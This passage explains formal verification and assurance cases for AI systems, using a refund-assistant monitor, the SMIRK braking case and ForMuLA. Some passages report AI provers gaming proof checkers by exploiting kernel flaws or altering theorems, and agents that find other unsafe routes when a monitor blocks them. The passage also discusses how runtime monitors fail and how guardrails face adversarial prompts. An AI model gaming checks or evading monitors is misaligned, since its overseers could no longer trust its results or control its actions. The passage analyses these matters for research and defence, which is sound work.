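With *n* = 4,096, the limit is 0.024% of the sum in brackets. It holds in whatever order the computer adds the terms, so it is useful for graphics processors, whose programs split a sum among many threads.

The three projects did not cover graphics processors. Two of them assume a single thread, while a graphics processor runs thousands at once. The result can then depend on which thread finishes first. Research tools such as GPUVerify have checked programs for graphics processors for such conflicts between threads since 2012. Checking for these conflicts is much narrower than proving that a whole inference engine, the software that runs a trained model, computes what it should.

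Even such a proof would cover only the arithmetic. If the weights cause the refund assistant to accept a false story, a correct engine will still produce that mistake. The proof would still be useful because it would rule out the engine as the cause of a wrong answer. It would also help close the gap between how verifiers model small networks and how computers run them. Developers could apply the same methods to a verifier such as the AI-written vibecheck.

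AI can also find bugs in this software without a full proof. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses an example in which Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, had Claude Opus 5.5 describe the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building AI agents, in formal languages. A couple of short prompts led to 16 proposed changes that fixed bugs, including some that depended on the order in which operations finished. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for the company Runtime Verification, consider the bugs real and the method excellent for finding them, but they point out that it does not show that the code is correct. A proof about a formal description applies to the software only if the two match, and here the model had written the description itself.

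### How a checked proof can mislead

The kernel guarantees only that the theorem follows from the definitions. People can still draw the wrong conclusion from it in several ways.

**The specification is too weak.** A monitor that refuses every refund satisfies the specification at the start of this section. So does one that sends each refund to whoever asks for it, as long as the total stays within the limit. The first fault would soon annoy customers, but the second could go unnoticed until someone exploited it. Similarly, a compression program that leaves every file unchanged meets the natural requirement that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. Proving that zlib follows RFC 1950 is stronger, because that document defines the compressed format.

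**The machine model is wrong.** The proof about the monitor treated amounts as ordinary whole numbers. Suppose the shop writes the monitor in Java with 32-bit numbers, where a sum above 2,147,483,647 wraps round to a negative number. A customer who has already received 5,000 cents asks for 2,147,483,647 more. The computed total is −2,147,478,649, which is below the amount paid, so the monitor approves a refund of 21 million dollars. The proof contains no mistake, but it doesn't apply to 32-bit arithmetic. A model of the actual instructions would have exposed the problem, because the theorem is false in that model.

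**Some of the running code has no proof.** A version of zlib written in Lean came with a Lean proof that decompression recovers the original data. But every compiled Lean program also depends on Lean's runtime, the C and C++ code that reserves memory and handles arrays, and a buffer overflow was found there. The proof treated an array as an ideal list of bytes, so it could not have revealed the overflow. Proofs about the complete compiled program avoid this gap because they include the runtime.

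The gap can also lie between components. SP1 Hypercube produces a short cryptographic proof that another program ran correctly, so that others can check the result without rerunning the program. It consists of "chips", sets of equations that each handle part of the work, such as one type of instruction. In October 2025 its developer, Succinct Labs, and the security company Nethermind announced that they would formally verify all the core chips in Lean. A bug in SP1 Hypercube later led Gunton (2026) to explain, in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, that the work had established strong security properties for certain parts of the system.

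In a design of this kind, proving that each chip is correct does not prove that the whole system is correct. Suppose one chip adds numbers correctly and another reads memory correctly. If no equation forces the adding chip to use the number that the memory chip read, a dishonest user can substitute a different number, and the system will accept a false result even though each chip meets its own specification. Only a theorem about the combined system would rule this out, and readers of an announcement that "all the core chips" are verified can easily assume that someone has proved one.

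### Who checks the specification?

Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis made the classic case against program proof in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979). They argued that mathematicians trust a theorem only after colleagues have read the proof, explained it to each other, simplified it and used the result in their own work, because this process exposes errors. Proofs about programs, they thought, are so long and dull that nobody will read them, so the process will never start. They also expected the specifications of real software to be about as long and complicated as the software itself, and to change constantly.

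For decades, practice seemed to support the critics of formal verification. Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, recalls that people long considered it useful only in niche cases, if at all. He attributes the new interest mainly to AI coding. Programmers understand less of the code that agents write, so they need another reason to trust it. AI also makes proofs easier to produce, and once writing code is very fast, most of the remaining gains come from making sure it is correct.

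The 1979 objection to unread proofs is much weaker now that a kernel can check 180 million lines, the last as thoroughly as the first. Keles accepts this but argues that the problem is now in what the kernel cannot check: the definitions, the model of the machine and the proof assistant itself. A bug report is easy to trust because a person can follow it and see the program fail. A proof is harder to trust because it makes a claim about every possible case, and one mistake in a definition can invalidate that claim.

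Keles also uses the social process described in 1979 to explain why people trusted seL4 and CompCert. Reviewers had examined these systems closely, others had built on them, and the researchers' reputations depended on having proved something worthwhile. The systems still had bugs. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified software" by perhaps a thousand, which is far more than this small community can examine. He wants people to stop using the phrase and instead say which properties of which program someone has proved.

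Proof by compiled program is one way to reduce the trusted base, the set of components that a proof assumes are correct. It removes the need to trust a compiler, and one model of the machine works for programs written in many languages. Leip adds that although proofs grow with the program, people have to examine the checker and the machine model only once. Keles considers this progress on a small part of the problem, since a model of the processor and of Linux is still large and must itself be checked.

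Developers can also test a specification. In the Anthropic project, Claude wrote an interpreter for part of Python and a proof that the interpreter follows a formal account of how Python behaves. The researchers then ran over 1.7 million random programs on this interpreter and on CPython, the standard one. Because the proof showed that the new interpreter follows the formal account, any difference could point to a mistake in that account. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the 850 or so differences were known special cases. DeepMind reinserted bugs for the same purpose. Such tests cover only a sample of cases, but a person can understand the results. Testers can check a machine model the same way, by running random instructions on the model and on a real processor.

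The third reply is to publish the assumptions. Keles credits Anthropic and DeepMind with stating the limits of their proofs and what one has to trust. Newzroom dot Africa's *AI agents produced machine-checked proofs that Signal's encryption code meets its security* (2026) reports that DeepMind has also released its proof files. Anthropic has invited others to check its work. Outsiders can review what has been published, but that review still has to be done.

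Opinions differ more on whether the proof assistant can be trusted. Kleppmann considers it virtually impossible to get an invalid proof past the kernel, because the kernel is small and itself verified. Keles notes that when people discuss new Lean proofs, they now consider whether a language model has exploited a flaw in the kernel. A human author is unlikely to find such a flaw by accident, but an AI that tries thousands of proofs until one passes is searching for anything the kernel accepts. The AI might also alter the theorem slightly or add the desired conclusion as an assumption. Comparator, a tool that Keles says is becoming standard for new Lean proofs, guards against these simpler tricks by checking that the theorem is the agreed one and that the proof uses only permitted assumptions. A second, independently written kernel would give some protection against flaws in the first.

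The specification problem is more serious for some properties than for others. "Exits normally on every input" is one short sentence that was used for all 239 entry points, so a few careful readers can check it for everyone. The tests behind it came from OSS-Fuzz, so the AI had less room to choose an easy goal. RFC 1950 is longer, but many programmers have worked with it for decades. Keles compares such components to a car's engine, whose correct behaviour engineers can define, and user interfaces to its seats, for which no formula exists. The shop's refund monitor is closer to the engine. Its specification fits on a page, and people who know the refund policy should read it, even if they have never seen a proof.

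## Can a language model or an AI agent be formally verified?

The shop can prove that its monitor never lets the refunds on an order exceed what the customer paid. Whether it can prove anything about the assistant behind the monitor depends on what the proof covers. The model's computation is easy to define but far too large to analyse. A single proposed action, such as a refund, is small enough for a program to check before it happens. The assistant's effect on the world matters most to people but is hard even to define.

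### The model's own computation

A language model has an unusually clean specification for such a large system. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) points out that the next token is a well-defined mathematical function of the model's weights and the tokens before it. The software that computes this function is complicated because it has to be fast. For instance, it reuses stored results when prompts begin the same way and handles many users' requests together. Keystone, a project with researchers at Imperial College London and the Swiss university EPFL, aims to prove that such software still computes the original function. A successful proof would mean, among other things, that text from one customer's request cannot leak into another's answer.

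A proof about the function itself has to cover every prompt. For example, it might show that no prompt makes the model approve a refund for an order that does not exist. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts of 1,000 tokens. Transformers of about 70,000 parameters are already difficult for the best verifiers.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2024) tried to shorten such proofs by first working out how a model does its task. They trained tiny transformers to pick the largest of a few numbers. With four numbers between 0 and 63, there are 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, so a computer can prove the model's exact accuracy by running it on all of them. A shorter proof uses the fact that the model attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output. The computer checks how much more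 attention the larger number gets in each of the 4,096 possible pairs, and how reliably the model copies each number. The proof has to allow for the worst results of these separate checks occurring together, so it gives a lower limit on the accuracy instead of the exact value.

The team compared 102 proof strategies on models trained from 151 random starting points. Shorter proofs required a better understanding of the mechanism, and a more faithful understanding gave tighter limits. The main obstacle was the small irregularities that no explanation accounted for. If 1,000 leftover terms each add or subtract 0.01 at random, they typically add up to about 0.3, but a proof that cannot use any pattern in them has to allow for a total of 10. In a deeper model, these allowances grow from layer to layer.

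Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) applied the method to another small task in *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations*. Their networks had one hidden layer and learned to combine two rearrangements of five objects, which gives 14,400 possible inputs. The proof ran three times as fast as checking every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. A language model would need a far greater speed-up.

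Another approach is to have the model prove each answer correct, which avoids having to prove anything about the model itself. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues trained a transformer to do this for greatest common divisors. If a model answers that the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30 is 6, it can add that 84 = 6 × 14, 30 = 6 × 5 and 3 × 30 − 84 = 6. The first two equations show that 6 divides both numbers. The third shows that any number that divides both also divides 6, so no common divisor can be larger than 6. A short program can check this proof, so users don't have to trust the model. But the method only works for questions whose right answers have checkable proofs, which excludes questions such as whether a customer is telling the truth.

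Researchers disagree about how much formal methods can guarantee for large models. *Formal Methods for Frontier AI Systems* (2026), the abstract of a June keynote at PLDI, disputes the view that these methods cannot scale. It describes frameworks that certify properties such as secure code generation, with guarantees that generalise better than benchmarks or red teaming. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published in August, nonetheless concludes that current methods cannot give strong assurance about how frontier systems behave. Both can be right, because a guarantee can be stronger than a benchmark score and still cover only a small part of what users might ask.

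### Checking an action before it runs

An AI agent acts through tools. When the refund assistant wants to pay a customer, it sends a structured request that contains an order number and an amount. The shop can write the monitor's rule for a refund of amount *a* on order *o* in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events:

**G** ( refund(*o*, *a*) → refunded(*o*) + *a* ≤ paid(*o*) ).

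**G** means "at every step" and the arrow means "only if".

Suppose a customer paid $80 for an order and has already received $50 back. The assistant now proposes a refund of $40, and the runtime monitor does the following:

1. It holds the request before it reaches the payment system, and reads the order number and the amount. It ignores the assistant's explanation.
2. It looks up the $80 and the $50 in the shop's own database, because the assistant might have these figures wrong.
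3. It evaluates the rule. Since 50 + 40 is more than 80, it blocks the request and returns an error.
4. If the assistant then asks for $30, the rule holds. The monitor releases the payment and raises the stored total to $80 in the same operation, so that two simultaneous requests cannot both pass on the old total.

Temporal logic can also express order. The rule "no refund until the customer has logged in" becomes a monitor with two states. It starts in a state that blocks all refunds, and a successful login moves it to a state that allows them. If the assistant submits a whole plan in advance, a checker can step through the plan and reject it if the refund comes before the login. The monitor still has to check each action as it happens, because the login may fail.

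A monitor cannot enforce every rule. If the shop requires that every complaint eventually gets an answer, the monitor can never report a violation, because the answer might still arrive. The shop has to set a deadline instead, such as 24 hours. The guarantee also depends on the database being right and on every payment passing through the monitor.

### Wrong rules and unfinished tasks

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce safe behaviour in agents. It identifies the specification as the bottleneck. Most shop managers do not write temporal logic, so a language model might translate their rules into it. On one benchmark, models translated plain descriptions into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems. The results were usually well formed, but only 24.8% to 34.2% had the right meaning.

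For the shop, a faulty translation of "no refund above the order value" might be

**G** ( refund(*o*, *a*) → *a* ≤ paid(*o*) ).

This formula is grammatical and looks right, but it limits each refund separately. A customer who paid $80 could receive $60 twice. A verifier would then correctly prove that the monitor enforces the wrong rule. Testing the formula on a few invented cases, including one with two refunds, would reveal the problem. The benchmark figures come from whole planning problems, so a one-line rule may be easier to translate, and newer models may do better.

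Runtime monitoring is the most mature way to enforce rules, according to Dantas and colleagues. In one study of household agents, it cut unsafe actions by 65.37%. But the guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences, and a task can go wrong even when each step is acceptable.

The review therefore uses the safe success rate, the share of all tasks that an agent completes correctly without breaking a safety rule. In a study on τ-Bench, which tests agents on customer-service tasks, monitors blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but the agents' safe success rate was below 5% in most settings. When a monitor blocked one action, the agents often found another unsafe way to proceed. Dantas and colleagues call this the verifier tax.

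Blocking 94% of unsafe actions also protects less when an agent keeps trying. If an agent attempts ten unsafe actions during a task and the monitor blocks each with a probability of 94%, independently of the others, it blocks all ten only 54% of the time. Even a perfect monitor only blocks the wrong action, and the agent still has to find the right one. The two reported figures do not show how many tasks the agents would have completed safely without a monitor, so they do not measure how much the blocking itself reduced that number.

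The evidence is thin. Evidence for the verifier tax comes from a single study, and Dantas and colleagues give seven of their nine main claims the lowest grade of certainty, which means further studies will probably produce substantially different figures. They rated only six of the 38 studies as having a low risk of bias. A single reviewer did the original screening, although three of the researchers later repeated the search and screening with good agreement (kappa = 0.81).

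A low safe success rate would mean that many of the shop's customers end up waiting for a member of staff. That is poor service, but it costs the shop less than paying false refunds, so the monitor is worth having even with an agent that handles refusals badly. To complete more tasks safely, the shop would need rules that cover whole plans, which Dantas and colleagues rank among the most important open problems.

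### Effects on the world

The most ambitious proposal would extend proof to an AI system's effects on the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks a proof that the system meets the specification, but the guarantee holds only as far as the world model is accurate.

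For an AI system that schedules power stations, the world model would describe how electricity flows through the grid, how demand varies and how often lines fail. The specification might require the chance of a blackout to stay below one in 1,000. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* also suggests limits on the probability of harm compared with what would happen if the system did nothing.

One way to prove such a limit is to give every state of the grid a danger score with these properties:

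- The score is never negative.
- It is at least 1 in every state that counts as a blackout.
- Under the proposed schedule, it does not rise on average from one step to the next.

If the score starts at 0.001, the chance of ever reaching a blackout is at most 0.001, because a higher chance would push the average score above its starting value. Finding a suitable score can be very hard, but a neural network can learn one. The verifier then only has to check the three properties. Ammann wants AI to search for scores like this and a small, trusted checker to verify them.

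ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, set up a programme in 2024 to put the idea into practice, with a budget of £59 million according to its *Safeguarded AI*. The programme originally aimed to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. Ammann writes that this was meant to build consensus that powerful AI should operate only through "gatekeepers" that verify what it does.

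Much of that plan has changed. In November 2025 ARIA stopped the part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI systems to use its tools, and moved the £18 million to developing the tools. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, said in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models would probably soon gain the necessary skills anyway. He had also thought it more likely than not that no applicant would be selected. ARIA later dropped a second round of funding for applications such as energy grids, although the first-round projects continue. Ammann, the current director, now considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely.

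The programme runs until the end of 2027 and concentrates on cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for the internet connections of power and water systems. A funding call that closed in July 2026 was based on the premise that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". Under the call, some teams would build security-critical components with proofs and others would attack them. Keystone received money from this call.

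ARIA's stated reasons for the change were the pace of AI progress and the prospects for international agreement, not a failure of the mathematics. Still, the new targets are much easier to specify. Engineers can state which data a firewall should let through because they design it. A specification for a general AI system would have to cover its effects on people and organisms, which nobody designed.

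Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) objects that a proof is about symbols and applies to the world only if the model behind it matches the world. Structural engineers already use models to estimate what a bridge can bear, but proponents of Guaranteed Safe AI hope for much stronger guarantees. To prove that a new molecule is harmless, for example, one would need a model that predicts its effects throughout the human body, and no such model exists. Even a perfect model would need more precise measurements of the starting conditions than anyone can make.

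Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the world model does not have to be complete. It can cover a single task and include its own uncertainty. For instance, it can allow a range of failure rates for a power line, and the proof must then hold for every rate in that range. A monitor can also compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a simpler backup controller when the two diverge.

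Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, replied in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that engineers should design systems to be verifiable instead of trying to verify existing ones. He also cited predictions that AI would prove theorems at a PhD level by 2026, and expected this to lead to many safety applications.

The forecast about theorem proving has held up well, as the recent proofs about compiled programs show. But better provers improve only the verifier. A model of the human body requires biological knowledge that proofs cannot supply. The replies are convincing for a power grid, where engineers know the equations and can install a backup, but much weaker for a general assistant that anyone can ask about anything.

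Harm is also hard to specify. Most people agree on what a blackout is, but the shop would struggle to define when its assistant manipulates a customer. Acceptable risk is also a matter of values. One of the open problems Ammann lists for the programme is how the people affected should take part in setting it.

Proofs of narrower security properties have more support. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, ranks them ninth in importance. It argues that such proofs cannot remove all risks but can secure a large share of the vulnerable components, and that AI coding agents could make the proofs affordable.

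### What the impossibility results rule out

Some critics argue that verifying AI is mathematically impossible. The oldest result they can cite is Rice's theorem, from 1953. It states that if some programs have a certain behavioural property and others lack it, no algorithm can always determine, correctly and in finite time, whether an arbitrary program has that property.

The reason is that such an algorithm would solve the halting problem, the problem of determining whether an arbitrary program ever stops, which Turing proved unsolvable. Suppose a checker could always determine whether a program will make a forbidden payment. To find out whether some program *Q* that never makes this payment itself ever stops, one could give the checker the program "run *Q*, then make the forbidden payment". This program makes the payment if and only if *Q* stops, so the checker's answer would show whether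 *Q* stops.

Rice's theorem rules out a checker that handles every program and never returns "don't know", but it allows proofs about particular programs, such as insertion sort or the refund monitor. It is also not the obstacle to verifying a fixed neural network. Computing one token from a prompt of limited length always takes a finite number of steps, and there are finitely many such prompts, so a computer could in principle check them all. The theorem becomes relevant when an agent writes and runs programs.

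NIST announced another result in June 2026, a proof by its scientist Apostol Vassilev. According to the announcement, no finite set of guardrails is "universally robust against adversarial prompts", so some prompt will always get past them. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. The proof concerns statements of the form

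"every program that outputs the prompt *x* is longer than *n* bits".

For any *n*, this is true of infinitely many prompts, because only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer. Suppose a checker could prove it for some prompt and a very large *n*. A program could then search through all prompts and proofs and output the first prompt *x* for which it finds a proof. This program would need a fixed amount of code plus the number *n*, which takes about log₂ *n* bits. It would be much shorter than *n* bits and would output *x*, which contradicts the statement. So for large *n*, the checker cannot prove any of these statements, although many are true.

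Vassilev's conclusion that every policy will miss some harmful prompts does not follow from the proof. The unprovable statement is about the length of the shortest program that outputs a prompt, and a filter can block the prompt without computing that length. The proof even takes *x* from the set of prompts that the policy already blocks. An assistant that accepts only ten fixed questions with harmless answers is a simple counterexample to the broad claim, because its guardrails are finite and no harmful prompt gets through. The argument does establish that no checker can prove every truth about prompts.

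The practical warning is better supported than the theorem. Vassilev cites a large and growing number of successful attacks on language models, so it would be unwise to assume that a general chatbot's current guardrails will hold. NIST recommends constantly searching for new weaknesses, updating regularly, and preparing to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. This advice is sensible whether or not a perfect filter is possible.

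*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives a more precise result. In its setup, an AI assistant writes programs, and a gatekeeper reads the code to decide whether each may run. The gatekeeper has one rulebook for permitting programs and another for forbidding them, and must back every decision with evidence that a machine can check in finite time. The table shows whether such evidence can exist for every program that breaks a rule, and whether it can exist for every program that obeys the rule.

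| Rule | Evidence for every violation? | Evidence for every compliant program? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Never let the published output depend on a secret | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |
| Any of these, judged only on the first *T* steps | Yes | Yes, but checking some programs takes about as long as running all *T* steps |

In the first row, a record of the program performing the forbidden action proves a violation, but no finite record of good behaviour proves that the program will never perform it. Pérez-Acle gives the example of a program that searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still an open problem when Pérez-Acle wrote. A mathematician might one day prove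 this program safe, but the theorem shows that no single rulebook can do so for every safe program. Adding rules helps, but any rulebook of *n* bits that makes no false approvals still fails to approve some compliant program of about *n* bits.

The theorem assumes that programs may use unlimited time and memory, and it describes the worst case. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that the difficulty is not typical and comes from programs built to cause it. He does not claim that gatekeeping is hopeless or that deployed agents will fail.

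A gatekeeper can avoid the problem by using a checkable list that includes every program it must admit and none that it must refuse, so it doesn't have to classify every possible program. The shop could accept only programs written in a restricted language that has no open-ended loops and sends every payment through the refund monitor. It would reject the Goldbach program, which is very probably safe, but it has no obligation to accept that program because customers don't need it to get refunds.

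## How is the evidence combined into an assurance case, and who checks it?

The shop now has several kinds of evidence about its refund assistant: a proof about the monitor, 30,000 test runs without a failure, and a sample of live conversations. Before the shop puts the assistant into service, someone has to work out what the evidence shows as a whole. An assurance case sets out that reasoning in writing. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use in a stated setting. When the main concern is harm, engineers usually call it a safety case.

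### Claims, arguments and defeaters

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes three basic parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence is something that establishes a fact, such as a test result. An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. The case also has to give the context, including the setting, the system version and any assumptions.

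Suppose the shop claims that false refunds will cost it at most $10,000 a year on average. The context is a million web-chat conversations a year with the current version of the assistant. The argument has four steps:

1. At most one conversation in 10,000 ends in a refund that the customer is not owed. The evidence is the 30,000 clean runs.
2. That makes at most 100 false refunds a year on average.
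3. No refund exceeds what the customer paid, which is $80 for an average order. The evidence is the proof about the monitor and the shop's sales records.
4. The average yearly loss is therefore at most 100 × $80 = $8,000.

A defeater is a reason such an argument could fail. It may concern the evidence, for instance if the simulated customers were more honest than real ones. It may also concern a step in the reasoning. For example, dishonest customers would probably choose expensive orders, and if these average $400, the loss could reach $40,000 even though all the evidence is correct. A defeater can also contradict the claim directly, as losses of $15,000 in the first three months would.

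The shop can respond by changing the system, gathering more evidence or weakening the claim. If the monitor sends every refund above $100 to a careful member of staff, the loss stays within $10,000 whichever orders people choose. The doubt about the simulated customers is harder to remove, so the shop may have to record it in the case and name the person who accepted the risk.

### AMLAS, stage by stage

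For a trained model, much of the argument concerns data. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) provides a process for collecting the evidence and patterns for arranging it. According to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023), AMLAS is for offline supervised learning, in which developers train a model on labelled examples before putting it into service.

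Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, applied AMLAS to SMIRK, a system that makes a simulated car brake for pedestrians. They published the complete case, with the code, the data and the other items that AMLAS requires, 34 in all. The method has six stages:

1. **Scoping.** The team decides which safety requirements of the whole system depend on the model, and in what setting. SMIRK must start emergency braking if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The setting is a single-lane country road in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.
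2. **Safety requirements.** The team turns these into requirements that it can test on the model. A workshop identified two hazards for SMIRK. If it misses a pedestrian, the driver can still brake, but if it brakes for a "ghost", the driver can do almost nothing. The model therefore has to recognise pedestrians once the radar predicts a collision within four seconds, and reject objects unlike those in its training data. Ten further requirements set out the details.
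3. **Data.** The team specifies what the data must contain and checks that they are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. It keeps separate sets for development, for the developers' own tests and for independent verification.
4. **Learning.** The developers choose a type of model and its settings, record their reasons and run their own tests. SMIRK uses YOLOv5s, an existing network for finding objects in pictures, with about 7.5 million parameters.
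5. **Verification.** People who did not develop the model check it on data that played no part in training. AMLAS also allows formal verification here, but Borg and colleagues considered it too immature for a network this complex.
6. **Deployment.** The team puts the model into the complete system, tests it in realistic scenarios and plans for the errors that remain.

Each stage ends with its own argument, and the team may return to an earlier stage if it finds a problem. SMIRK's top claim is that its pedestrian-recognition component meets its assigned safety requirements within the stated setting. The case assumes these are the right requirements and cites the hazard workshop as support.

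### SMIRK's data and its monitor

All the pictures come from a simulator. Eight human figures each walk or run along 616 scripted paths, and five plain shapes, such as a cone and a cube, each cross the road 20 times. The team wrote 20 requirements for the data. For instance, the pictures must show pedestrians at all distances from 10 to 100 metres, and the box that marks a pedestrian may be at most 10% larger than necessary.

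Half the figures are men, three are women and one is a child. This is close to the pattern of pedestrian deaths in Sweden, where 57% are men, but the team raised the share of women to reduce the risk of bias. The simulator had no girls and no female road workers.

The team divided the data by human figure. The model trained on three adults in casual or business clothes, while the verification set contains a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker. This makes the test demanding, because the model must recognise people who look different from those it trained on. However, the training data included no children or road workers, although SMIRK has to brake for both.

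The out-of-distribution monitor, which detects inputs unlike the training data, is a second neural network called an autoencoder. It compresses the part of the picture around a detected object to about 3% of its size and then rebuilds it. Because it learned to do this on the training pictures, it usually rebuilds familiar objects well and unfamiliar ones badly. If the average squared difference between the original and the copy exceeds 0.004, SMIRK treats the object as an anomaly and leaves the braking to the driver. Once rejected, an object stays rejected, whatever later pictures show. The monitor ignores objects closer than 10 metres, where it could not reliably tell a cylinder from a person.

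### What the tests found

The verification set contains 208,884 pictures. The table gives the main results with and without the monitor.

| Measure | Limit | Model alone | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians correctly found within 80 m, as a share of all pictures | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m, as a share of all pictures | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per picture within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
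| Runs of five pictures with at least two misses, within 80 m | At most 1% in the requirements, 3% in the test | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Without the monitor, the model produces too many false detections. About half of the 330 false detections within 80 metres were pyramids. The rest were mostly children whom the model had found but marked with a badly fitting box, so braking for them would have been right. The monitor rejected every plain shape and cut the false detections to 23, but it also caused 2,762 additional misses. The trade-off may still be worthwhile, since a driver can compensate for a missed pedestrian more easily than for a false detection.

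They conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements, but their own figures raise two doubts. One concerns the written requirement that 99% of the runs of five pictures contain no more than one miss, which allows 1% to fail. The test allowed 3%. With the monitor, 2.3% fail, so SMIRK passes the test but not the written requirement.

The other doubt concerns the construction worker, who appears in 2,546 of the 2,762 additional misses, compared with 203 for the child and 13 for the businesswoman. All of these misses occurred within 50 metres. Since the three figures follow the same scripted paths, about 29,000 of the 87,012 close-range pictures of pedestrians should show him. SMIRK would then miss him in about 9% of them, above the 7% limit it meets on average. This is probably because he looks least like the people in the training data, so the monitor flags him as an anomaly. Borg and colleagues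 checked the limits separately for children, whom they considered the most difficult group, but not for the construction worker.

On its own, the model also missed 16% of people who were only partly in the picture. With the monitor, SMIRK missed 22%. The team recorded this weakness in the log of known errors that AMLAS requires.

To test the complete system, the team used 25 scenarios with a pedestrian, chosen from 2,430 possible combinations so that every pair of conditions, such as "child" and "fast car", occurs at least once. SMIRK braked in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the two collisions, the pedestrian was only 15 metres away, and the car slowed from 11 to 3.1 metres per second before the impact. In the other, a pedestrian 20 metres away ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, and the car hit her at 15.99 metres per second. A car that brakes hard should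 lose much of its speed over that distance, and Borg and colleagues do not explain why this one barely slowed. Both scenarios count as passed because the test was whether SMIRK started to brake.

Thirteen scenarios with plain shapes produced no ghost braking, and all 38 scenarios passed again after the team randomly varied the scenarios' numerical values by up to 10%. The construction worker appears in four of the 38, so the car braked for him in all eight runs. This does little to settle the doubt about him, because if SMIRK ignored him in 9% of encounters, it would still pass eight independent trials 47% of the time.

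The case also leaves larger gaps. The simulated world contains only what the team puts there, so the model has had little exposure to the bushes, signs and animals of a real roadside. All the plain shapes have the same simplified radar signature, and more realistic signatures might change the results. The case does not cover deliberate attacks. Borg and colleagues warn that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle. The case is useful as a worked example, and it shows how much effort an assurance case takes even for one model on an almost empty road.

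### Proofs about the life of a bearing

SMIRK's case contains no formal proof. ForMuLA, an April 2023 study by the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA) and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace, examined what proofs could add. Its example is a neural network that estimates how long a mechanical bearing in an aircraft will last, using measurements taken over time. Maintenance staff use the estimate on the ground, so an error does not directly affect an aircraft in flight.

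Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, turned requirements for this network into mathematical properties. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* includes the same kind of network among its benchmarks, with three kinds of property. The numbers here are invented:

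- **Robustness:** a small change in the measurements causes only a small change in the estimate. An error of 1% in a sensor might be allowed to shift the estimate by at most ten hours.
- **Monotonicity:** signs of growing wear never lead to a longer estimate. If vibration rises more steeply over the period, the estimate must not go up.
- **"If-then" ranges:** if the measurements lie in one range, the estimate lies in another. Very strong vibration might have to give an estimate below 100 hours.

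For a history of measurements *x*₀ and an estimate *f*(*x*₀), the first property has the form

if |*x* − *x*₀| ≤ *ε*, then |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*₀)| ≤ *δ*.

Ideally, a proof would cover every *x*₀, meaning every history a bearing could have. Kirov and colleagues instead checked the properties around each point in a test dataset. This makes the problem much easier, because *f*(*x*₀) is a known number and the verifier only has to analyse the inputs near *x*₀. But the proofs apply only to bearings whose measurements are close to a tested case. The team left it to future work to establish how well these local results represent the general requirement.

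They combined abstract interpretation, which can prove a property, with simulation, which can find a counterexample where abstract interpretation is inconclusive. If the simulation finds none, it remains unknown whether the property holds.

The properties also don't cover accuracy. A network that output 500 hours for every bearing would be perfectly robust, and its estimate would never rise with wear. An "if-then" range would catch the error only if someone had specified a case where 500 hours is too long. Engineers still have to compare the estimates with how long real bearings last and check that the data represent the bearings in service. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) reports that ForMuLA used statistical methods to check data quality.

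EASA concluded that formal methods can provide evidence for several of its objectives for machine learning, but that the tools have to scale better. Cofer, who works at Collins, expects that a network with a few well-defined numerical inputs could meet the requirements even for the most critical functions, while complex networks such as those that process images cannot do so yet.

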